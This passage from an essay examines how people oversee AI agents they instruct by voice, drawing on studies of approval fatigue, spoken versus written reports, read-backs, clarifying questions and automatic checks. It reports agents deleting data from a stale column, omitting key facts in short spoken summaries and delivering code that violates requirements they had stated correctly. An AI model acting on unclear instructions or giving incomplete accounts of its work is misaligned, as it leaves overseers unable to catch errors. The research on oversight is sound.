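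Physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit an AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note themselves, and the edited notes resembled the AI's drafts more closely than the physicians' own earlier notes. Three other physicians then rated all the notes without knowing how they had been written. On a five-point scale, editing raised the drafts' average score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23 but lowered correctness from 4.45 to 4.38. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and the drop disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a case. The physicians seem to have made good drafts more concise, but there is no sign that they made them more accurate overall. In the full analysis, both the edited and unedited drafts scored higher for correctness than the notes the physicians had written themselves, which averaged 4.20, so a physician can benefit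 from using a draft even when reviewing it adds little.

### From patient notes to agents

Clinicians have several advantages over people who review an agent's work. They usually took part in the conversation the note describes, and they know the patient. They are also legally responsible for what they sign, as Kuhn points out, which gives them a strong reason to read it. The wholesale manager didn't watch her agent go through the database, and may know little about most of the customers whose records it deleted. If clinicians miss errors despite these advantages, she will probably miss some too, but we can't estimate how many from the medical error rates.

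In other ways, the manager's job may be easier. A scribe's note covers dozens of separate facts, and without a recording, the doctor can check many of them only against her memory. But the manager can ask for a count of deleted customers with open disputes, which should be zero, and a programmer can run tests. We can't tell from medical notes whether people who speak to agents make these checks or simply approve what the agent proposes.

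The biggest difference is that clinicians give a scribe content, not goals. A doctor compares the note with what happened during the visit, which doesn't depend on how she phrased a request. The manager has to compare the result with what she wanted, which she may not have fully worked out when she spoke. If she never decided whether a customer with a small unpaid bill counts as "in dispute", she has no earlier decision to check the result against.

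Omissions are probably hard to spot in an agent's report too, because the difficulty comes from reading a finished text and not from anything specific to medicine. The report might correctly give the cut-off date, the number of customers deleted and the column the agent used to find disputes, but leave out that nobody has updated that column for two years. A doctor might notice an omission because she remembers what the patient told her, but the manager would have to think to ask the accounts department.

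## How people check an agent's work when it reports aloud

If the manager is on a call with her agent, she may hear only one sentence, such as "I've deleted 4,312 old customers and kept the ones in dispute," instead of getting a full report.

People who speak to agents might miss more errors because they hear less than they would have read and can't look back at it. Another possible explanation is that people who choose to speak never meant to check closely. A written report would help in the first case but would do little for people who don't intend to read it.

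### What a spoken update leaves out

In calls, Cursor usually gives a short spoken update instead of the full written reply, which is sensible because a listener can't skim. The full reply is presumably still in the chat, but the user may not have it in view. On an iPhone, for example, she can start a call through Siri and mute it or hang up from the lock screen.

Consumer assistants also tend to include less in spoken replies than in written ones. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of four assistants the same account of a fight that had left the user injured, 30 times by voice and 30 times by text. All 120 written replies advised the user to get medical care.

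| Assistant | Median words, voice | Median words, text | Voice replies advising medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76 | 217 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 44 | 404 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 113 | 118 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 42 | 388 | 10 of 30 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the missing advice, because GPT's replies were about equally long in both forms. But the GPT voice replies without the advice had a median of only 26 words, compared with 140 for those that included it, so some were very short despite the similar overall medians. Their evidence from Gemini is better. When they sent the recordings to another Gemini model through the API, its replies had a median of 45 words and always included the advice, so a short reply can evidently include the most important point.

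This experiment was about how assistants respond to someone in distress, not how people review an agent's work, but it does show that a shorter reply can leave out something the user needs. A full written report might have named the "disputed" column and reminded the manager that it is out of date. The spoken sentence gives her only the number of deletions and a reassurance.

### Listening and reading

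Suppose the agent read out its whole report instead. People generally understand a text about as well by ear as by eye, according to Clinton-Lisell (2021), in *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies with 4,687 participants of various ages. It expresses the difference in comprehension scores as

g = (readers' mean − listeners' mean) / standard deviation

Readers scored slightly higher than listeners overall (g = 0.07), but the difference could easily be due to chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average reader would do better than about 53% of listeners.

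Reading had a small advantage over listening (g = 0.13) when readers could set their own pace. When the experimenter set the pace, the estimate favored listening but was too imprecise to rely on. Clinton-Lisell found a larger advantage for reading (g = 0.36) on questions that required people to infer something the text didn't state. An advantage of that size would put the average reader ahead of about 64% of listeners. There was no difference on questions about what the text stated outright.

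Reviewing an agent's work depends heavily on inference. The manager can easily understand that the agent kept the customers who were in dispute, but to find the mistake she has to ask herself how it identified them.

A reader can stop at a doubtful sentence and go back to an earlier one, while a listener has to remember the earlier sentence and keep up with the next. *Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important*, a comparison of reading and listening comprehension, gives this as a reason listeners may depend more on memory and sustained attention. At 150 words a minute, a listener whose attention lapses for two seconds misses five words. On a call she can ask the agent to repeat them, but only if she notices she missed something. It isn't clear that listeners' attention lapses more often than readers'. *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* reports slightly more mind wandering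 among listeners, but the difference wasn't significant.

Listening instead of reading may reduce accuracy more for people who work in a second language. In *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?*, native speakers judging whether sentences were grammatical scored 94.1% when they heard them and 94.9% when they read them. Second-language speakers did about 8% worse when listening than when reading, although they heard every sentence twice.

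### Whether listeners notice errors

Comprehension tests use texts that people have no reason to doubt. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, tested how people judge information that may be wrong. In two experiments with about 400 people each, participants either read short answers from a search engine or heard the same words from a smart speaker, and rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one.

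| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Second experiment, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Errors lowered the ratings only about half to two thirds as much when people heard the answers as when they read them. But readers weren't very critical either, and gave the inaccurate answers more than 5 out of 7. Listeners and readers differed on those answers by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

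An agent's written reply usually appears in a chat rather than as a search result, so comparing voice with typing requires comparing spoken replies with chat replies. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Across two experiments, 1,222 people heard information from a voice assistant, watched a chatbot type it out, or read it as an encyclopedia entry. Some passages contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. One passage, described in the University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading*, listed the typical symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have them.

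In both experiments, people who listened were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate passages than people who read the encyclopedia entry. Listeners also did worse than chatbot readers in the first experiment (p = 0.02), but in the second the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.67), and chatbot readers did worse than encyclopedia readers. Part of the problem may therefore be the conversational format rather than the sound. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports this, since its participants found false health information more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article, with no voice involved. Someone who types to an agent and reads its chatty reply may already be less critical than someone reading a plain report.

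Being unable to look back may be only part of the explanation. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 people, found that participants rated a system's information as more accurate when it came as speech and text together than as text alone, even though they could read the words in both cases. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, listeners reported as much mental effort as readers, so they probably didn't feel they were being careless.

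All these participants judged general information they hadn't asked for and had no stake in. They rated its credibility and didn't have to mark errors. The manager knows her customers and would suffer from a mistake, so she might listen more critically. The experiments make it plausible that people miss somewhat more when they listen than when they read, but they don't show how much more an agent's user would miss.

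### Vibe coding and the selection problem

The best-known description of someone speaking to an agent and not checking its work is Andrej Karpathy's February 2025 post coining the term "vibe coding", which Willison (2025) reproduces. He talked to Cursor through SuperWhisper, a dictation app, and barely touched the keyboard. He always clicked "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs.

Karpathy dictated his instructions, but the changes appeared on his screen, so hearing the results can't explain why he chose not to read them. He says it was because the models had become so good, and he mentions the dictation separately. He also describes asking for trivial things, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, where a mistake would do very little harm.

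Speaking might still have made him less careful. But he might also have started speaking because he had stopped reading and editing code, and so had little use for a keyboard. Or his trust in the model and the low stakes could have led him both to speak and to skip the diffs. A single case can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can many cases if people choose for themselves when to speak.

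To see why, suppose that voice has no effect at all. People do 500 throwaway tasks and 500 important ones, and they accept 80% of the throwaway results and 20% of the important results unread, however they gave the instruction. But they speak for 300 of the throwaway tasks and only 100 of the important ones. The shares they accept unread are then

spoken: (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100) / 400 = 65%

typed: (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 400) / 600 = 40%

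The apparent 25-percentage-point increase with voice comes entirely from what people used it for. A different mix of users could make voice look safer than typing. For example, if most voice users were like Jeremy Rose, the OpenAI engineer who speaks because of an injury but reads the results on screen, voice would be associated with careful review without causing it.

### How often people approve without reading

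People who type to agents also approve many actions without reading them closely, and any effect of voice would be in addition to this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. 64% of them said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

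People who said they reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Among the 52% who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than people who didn't. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

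Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips such requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. So we can't infer from the approval rate how many users read the requests.

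Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring this. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Willison, who is more skeptical of Anthropic's other safety claims, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

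Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those plans must be rejected because users changed their minds, not because the plans were wrong, but users can hardly reject so many without reading at least part of them.

This limits where voice could do much harm. If people already miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, voice users who missed every one would miss only about 16% more (100 / 86.4 = 1.16). People review plans more carefully, so voice could do more harm there. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, so many people now see few permission requests. They are left to review mainly the plan, the changes and the agent's report, and a spoken summary shortens all three.

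Records of finished code also show how much of an agent's work people accept, though not how much of it they read. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which somebody has to accept. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with an agent, most of them without revision, much as they did with pull requests people wrote themselves. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), developers accepted an average of 74.1% of agents' contributions unmodified. As with the unedited notes from AI scribes, the unrevised changes may have been correct, or nobody may have read them.

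Often, the only person who checks an agent's work is the one who ran it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Of the changes that projects accepted, the person who had run the agent was the one who accepted 81% of those by Codex, 84% of those by Claude Code and 95% of those by Cursor.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project. Programmers kept 65% of what the agent wrote in those sessions, and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers note that the higher figure could mean better work from the agent or less scrutiny from the user. Higher acceptance among voice users would be just as ambiguous. In 37% of the sessions where the agent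 wrote nearly all the code, the user kept correcting the agent in detail, so letting an agent write everything doesn't mean accepting everything it writes.

None of these figures separates people who speak from people who type.

### Questioning the agent while it works

The best argument for voice is that a conversation lets people catch mistakes before the work is finished. During a call, Cursor's users can ask what changed in a diff, check on a run or search earlier messages. If the manager asks how the agent is identifying disputes and hears that it is using the "disputed" column, she can stop it before it deletes anything. That would help more than carefully reading the list of deleted customers afterwards.

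In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because it had misunderstood the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been replacing approvals with interruptions. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, though, and many of the others had nothing to do with errors, such as when Claude was slow or had already helped enough.

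Conversation may also help people notice missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) had people consider a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. Those who learned about the restaurant through a conversation, including a recorded phone call, judged it more harshly and were more likely to remember the omission than those who saw an ordinary listing. If listening simply made people less critical, one would expect the opposite. But the researchers attribute the result to suspicion about why someone would withhold the grade, and a manager has no such reason to suspect her agent. In their illustration, a customer also asks for the grade and gets an evasive answer, which makes the omission hard to miss, whereas an agent that has never considered whether its data is up to date won't sound evasive.

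People can also question an agent by typing. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted, corrected or otherwise objected in about half of all turns. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers asked the agent to explain its changes in 11% of their prompts. Those who worked step by step supplied expert knowledge in 64% of their requests for changes, compared with 47% for those who handed over the whole task at once. If speaking leads more people to work step by step, they may give the agent more of the knowledge it needs. But these developers chose their own way of working, so this comparison also has a selection problem.

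Voice would help people catch more errors only if they asked more questions than they would type, and asked the right ones. Levallois, on nocodefunctions, noticed that Codex's voice answers when he stops talking but doesn't prolong the conversation without good reason, so the user has to think of the questions. The spoken answer is also the agent's own account of its work, so a user who hears that a diff looks fine still has to look at the diff to check it. Someone who talks to the agent on a walk has other things to attend to, and Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

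No published study appears to have randomly assigned agent users to voice or text and counted the errors they missed. Such a study would need to vary speaking and listening separately. If text users caught 13.6% of planted errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and voice users caught half that share, about 310 people in each of two groups, fewer in total than Anthropic hired, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

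## Which checks can restore precision

If speaking makes instructions less precise, a tool may still catch the problem before the agent acts. Shneiderman attributed much of the drawback of speaking to human memory, and a tool can help with that by recording details or prompting the user for them. But a safeguard that works against one kind of error can be useless against another. For example, a reader can find a misheard word in the text, but not a requirement that nobody mentioned.

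### Showing what the software heard

A tool that rewrites speech can show the word-for-word transcript beside the new version, with the changes marked. If the manager says "the ones still in dispute" and the tool shortens this to "disputed customers", the new version looks fine by itself, but the marks let her see that "still" is gone. Without them, she would have to read both versions in full, and reading a three-minute dictation once already takes about two minutes.

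The comparison doesn't help catch recognition errors, because if the software mistakenly transcribed a word as "note", both versions contain "note". It doesn't expose vague wording either, since "old" is equally vague in both. Experiments showing that rewriting can lose information support the comparison, but they didn't test the display itself.

*VoCa* (Ge, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice agent that writes and draws on a shared canvas while it talks. As the user speaks, a note on the canvas fills with the main points. When the user finishes, the system turns the note into a summary and doesn't display the transcript. One participant wanted to correct misrecognized text.

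Eighteen students and recent graduates used the system for five days and held 251 conversations. Several asked the agent to write down things they wanted to keep, including one who was learning Dutch and couldn't remember examples just from hearing them. Twelve wanted to edit the canvas directly, which the design didn't allow. Seven said they sometimes struggled to follow the speech and the canvas at once, and one put the phone aside while the agent spoke and looked at the canvas afterwards.

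The system detected the end of a turn automatically by default, but participants made 83% of their turns in a manual mode, where they decided when to stop recording. One participant explained that automatic input left too little time to think. This suggests that letting people pause is a popular fix, and it takes little work to add.

Ge and colleagues had no speech-only group and didn't count errors. Their participants mostly wanted explanations, plans and information, and didn't delegate tasks that could cause damage. The study is therefore better evidence of what people want from a visible workspace than of whether it makes them more precise. People may not choose the most effective arrangement, since Korkmaz and colleagues found that voice input with text output was efficient but less liked.

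### Repeating the instruction back

Read-back means repeating an instruction to the person who gave it, for confirmation, before acting on it. In air traffic control, the pilot repeats the controller's instruction along with the aircraft's call sign, and the controller corrects any mistake. If the pilot just answers "roger", the controller can't check whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly.

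Researchers have listened to recordings to measure how often this goes wrong. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight American centers that handle aircraft between airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours from one center. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies from control towers and approach control, which guides aircraft near airports.

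| Recordings | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller didn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eight centers (Cardosi) | 27 of 3,576 instructions (0.76%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Kansas City (Lennertz and colleagues) | 9 of 1,169 (0.77%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Towers, 1990s (reviewed by Chen, Kopald and colleagues) | 1% or less | 40% |
| Approach control, a later study (same review) | 6% | 92% |

The top two rows together give 5 uncorrected errors out of 36, or 14%. That fits the statement in *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) that these controllers detect up to 90% of wrong read-backs. The 92% in the bottom row is so different that the researchers probably counted errors differently. The later study offers the same explanation. Even the better figures come from trained people who use standard phrases and check read-backs all day, so a manager who talks to an agent twice a week may well do worse.

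Uncorrected read-back errors rarely lead to accidents. Chen, Kopald and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorization, for every 163,000 wrong read-backs that controllers miss. Controllers also watch where the aircraft goes and can step in, but nobody has time to step in when an AI agent deletes thousands of records in a few seconds.

Long instructions are harder to repeat. Cardosi counted the pieces of information in each instruction and found that the error rate doubled from 0.7% for three pieces to 1.4% for four. Instructions with five or more made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors, which implies an error rate of about 5%. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) found the same tendency in 50 hours of recordings from five busy approach facilities and recommended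 shorter messages.

Software won't lose the fifth item as a pilot might, but the person listening to the readback still has to compare five items with what she meant. An agent could read back only the action, the target and the exceptions, since reading back a ten-minute ramble would be pointless.

The target of an instruction needs particular attention. Cardosi found 29 cases in which the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and controllers cleared up only 39% of these mismatches. A manager could similarly confirm the right action without noticing that the agent is about to perform it on the wrong database.

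Hospitals use much the same procedure. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the body that accredits American hospitals expects whoever receives a spoken order to write it down or enter it in a computer, read it back and get confirmation. In the example from AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, a colleague repeats a blood pressure reading and the person who called it out answers "Correct." *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) reports a benefit from the practice, as its title indicates.

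Staff often don't repeat orders back, though. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, a study of emergency treatment for serious injuries, found that teams repeated and confirmed 111 of 151 spoken medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 orders for blood. An accident had prompted the study. A young woman with type O-negative blood received O-positive after someone gave an incomplete spoken order. A nurse who repeated that order accurately might still not have known which blood type to fetch.

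Aviation is also moving some routine instructions from speech to text. Since Lennertz and colleagues wrote, American centers have begun sending radio frequencies and altitudes to the cockpit as written messages. Pilots can reread these messages and can't mishear them, but a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread a message.

### Asking before starting

Clarifying questions can bring out information that the instruction lacks. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared them with a simpler remedy, a checklist reminding people to state the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each did eight small tasks from a raw prompt, from a prompt improved with the checklist, and after asking one to three questions. The average scores out of 8 were 5.67 with the raw prompt, 7.50 with the checklist and 6.67 with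 the questions, which also took an extra exchange.

This comparison favors checklists, so it is a weaker reason to prefer them than it seems. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input", while the checklist version asked for Python code that tests whether a string is a palindrome. The person who wrote the second prompt had already done the hard part, deciding what the program should do. Ghosh and two colleagues also scored the answers themselves, knowing which prompt had produced each one. With Claude, questions did slightly better than the checklist (7.38 against 7.25). A checklist probably helps people who know what they want but forget to say it. Someone dictating could keep one on the screen.

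Larger tests show that agents' questions help a great deal but do not recover every requirement. In the Upwork experiment by Li and colleagues, one model regained 62% of the success it had lost to incomplete requirements by questioning a simulated client, and another regained 52%. Across nine models, agents on average drew out only 34–54% of the missing requirements in full before they stopped asking. The simulated client also answered from a complete list of requirements, whereas a real client may not have decided yet what she wants, although a good question can prompt her to decide.

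The timing of questions also matters. When the same two models could keep asking while they wrote the code, their success fell from 49% to 26% for one and from 39% to 13% for the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the newer answers. Similarly, *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found that the strongest models' success roughly halved when simulated users revealed requirements gradually, and that the agents often forgot requirements they had already received.

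*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested timing by giving agents the missing information at set points in a task. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time if agents received the goal a tenth of the way through. This fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, no better than the 40% for agents that never received it. Timing mattered less for missing constraints in coding tasks, where agents that learned of them near the end still did better than those that never did. Code can be rewritten, though, so this result may not apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records.

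When nothing required them to ask for clarification, the agents asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through; Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through; and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but a tool can also require them to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) added a stage in which the model Qwen 3 Coder could only ask questions, because it often skipped its chance to ask.

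A compulsory stage can annoy people with needless questions. *ClarEval* (2026) marks agents down for these, on the view that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. But some people who tried VoCa complained that it asked too few. One didn't know how to continue when the agent outlined a schedule and stopped, and wanted it to ask about fixed commitments.

### Having the agent write the specification

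An agent can turn what it heard into a written specification and wait for the person to approve it, instead of asking about each gap. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* recommends asking for the smallest specification that would let another agent do the work safely. It should list assumptions, things the agent should not do, unusual cases, open questions and the conditions a correct result must meet. A different agent then looks for contradictions and for ways to meet the written conditions while violating the intent.

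Having the agent write up a spoken instruction suits people who ramble, because they can talk in any order and then read something organized. It also exposes guesses that a read-back would leave hidden. If the agent writes "Delete customers whose disputed column is empty" instead of repeating "delete the customers who aren't in dispute", the manager can see which column it is relying on.

According to the essay, a specification can be exact and still wrong, because "it says what you wrote, not what you meant". It can also grow too long, and old plans left in an agent's instructions can confuse the agent about which plans still apply. The recommended amount of detail therefore depends on the job. A small task needs a goal, a few examples and clear conditions. Work that passes from one agent to another needs more, because the second agent will treat the first one's misunderstanding as fact.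 Live voice sessions in which one agent talks and another does the work include this kind of handover.

The essay describes a practitioner's experience and includes no measurements. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose two models did far better when given the complete requirements than after asking questions. But those requirements were correct and complete from the start, whereas an agent working from a dictated prompt has to guess some of its requirements.

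An accurate specification doesn't guarantee accurate work, either. In about 6–8% of all the requirements Li and colleagues tested, an agent explained the requirement correctly and then delivered software that failed the test for it. One model correctly stated that its program should reject malformed data, but its code converted some malformed data into a valid empty list, an error nobody would have found by reading the specification.

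### Independent checkers and tests

A checker is most useful if it has information the author doesn't. Medical transcriptionists removed most errors from dictated notes because they could replay the recording, whereas the Wuhan program RadCLARE had only the text. A second agent that reads the manager's transcript can flag "old" as vague, but it can't discover that she said "not". A second speech recognizer might detect the "not" if it processed the recording independently.

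Specialized knowledge can help too. In one case described by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, hospital staff took the antibiotic Zosyn from a night cabinet after the pharmacists had gone home. The next day the pharmacy told the nurses that Zosyn was a derivative of penicillin, and they stopped it. By then the patient had received two doses, without harm. A knowledgeable checker could also be too late to prevent an agent's mistaken deletions if it reviews them the next morning.

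Researchers have also built automatic checkers for read-backs. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes one that extracts the call sign, command and value from the controller's instruction and the pilot's read-back and compares them, so it can accept a read-back that leaves out unimportant words. These programs miss some errors. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". One automatic checker accepted the read-back, while a language model caught the error.

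False alarms may be the bigger obstacle, because wrong read-backs are so rare. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* reports a system that detected 81% of them in real recordings. Suppose it also raised a false alarm on 5% of correct read-backs, a made-up figure. In 10,000 instructions with an error rate of 0.77%:

real errors detected: 77 × 0.81 = 62

false alarms: 9,923 × 0.05 = 496

Only one alarm in nine would be real, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Spoken instructions to agents probably contain far more errors than a controller's, so a larger share of the alarms would be real.

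Executable tests avoid the problem of tired reviewers, since a program checks a condition the same way every time. They suit conditions that somebody can state exactly. The manager could first run the deletion on a copy of the database and test that no deleted customer has an open contested invoice. But if the agent writes the test and uses the outdated "disputed" column again, the deletion will pass. The test has to use another source, such as the accounts department's own list. Writing the test also takes thought, and a manager who can state the condition precisely enough to test it could have put it in the instruction.

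### The customer records again

Read-back and clarifying questions protect the manager against different mistakes. Suppose she says "clean up the old customer records, but not the ones still in dispute", and the software transcribes "not" as "note". If the agent reads the transcript aloud, she may well approve it, because it differs from what she said by only one vowel. She is much more likely to object if the agent states its plan: "I'll delete the old customer records, including those in dispute, and give you a list of the disputed ones."

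A clarifying question might not help here. The agent would probably ask what "old" means, but it would have no reason to ask about the disputes because, as far as it can tell, she has already settled that.

Now suppose the transcription is perfect but she forgets to mention the disputes. The agent reads back "I'll delete the old customers", and she confirms it because that is what she asked for. A question could save the records if the agent looked at the invoices before starting. It might ask, "37 of these customers have an open contested invoice. Should I delete them too?"

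That depends on the agent noticing the invoices, and agents are poor at spotting omissions. With a fixed question such as "Which old customers should I keep?", the agent doesn't have to notice anything, because the manager can supply the missing exception from her own knowledge of the business. This could still fail if she answered "none" without thinking.

### When people stop reading the confirmations

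All these safeguards may fail because people can approve a read-back or a specification as carelessly as anything else. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Hospital staff also skip checks, even though their mistakes can kill. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. An extra confirmation may even do harm if it makes people feel that somebody has checked.

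The usual advice is to reserve checks for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. The people who would do the checking seem to agree. In a survey of 92 staff at a public hospital, reported in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, all three staff groups gave the highest possible median rating to read-backs for important tasks that affect patient safety. They also rated lack of time as a serious barrier, and many found it hard to decide which messages needed a read-back.

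A rough calculation shows why the choice matters. A check is worth making if

p × c × L > t

where p is the chance of an error, c is the share of errors the check catches, L is the time lost if an error gets through, and t is the time the check takes. Suppose that p is 10% and c is 50%. If a wrong deletion would cost the manager ten hours of reconstruction, the check saves 30 minutes on average and is easily worth two. If the agent is changing the padding on a sidebar and a mistake takes two minutes to fix, the check saves six seconds, less than it takes to read most confirmations.

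The calculation also understates the harm of needless checks, because c isn't fixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests, so a confirmation request about padding may make the manager less likely to read the one about deletion.

Someone still has to decide which actions are dangerous, and agents can't yet do this reliably on their own. Ji and colleagues found that agents were almost as likely to go ahead with an unclear instruction when a mistake would spread to shared systems as when it wouldn't. A tool could instead follow fixed rules, such as always requiring confirmation for permanent deletions, payments and outgoing email. It could also make fewer actions permanent. If the agent archived the old customers' accounts for 90 days, the manager could restore a disputed account when the customer's lawyer called, even if she had approved the move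 without reading it.
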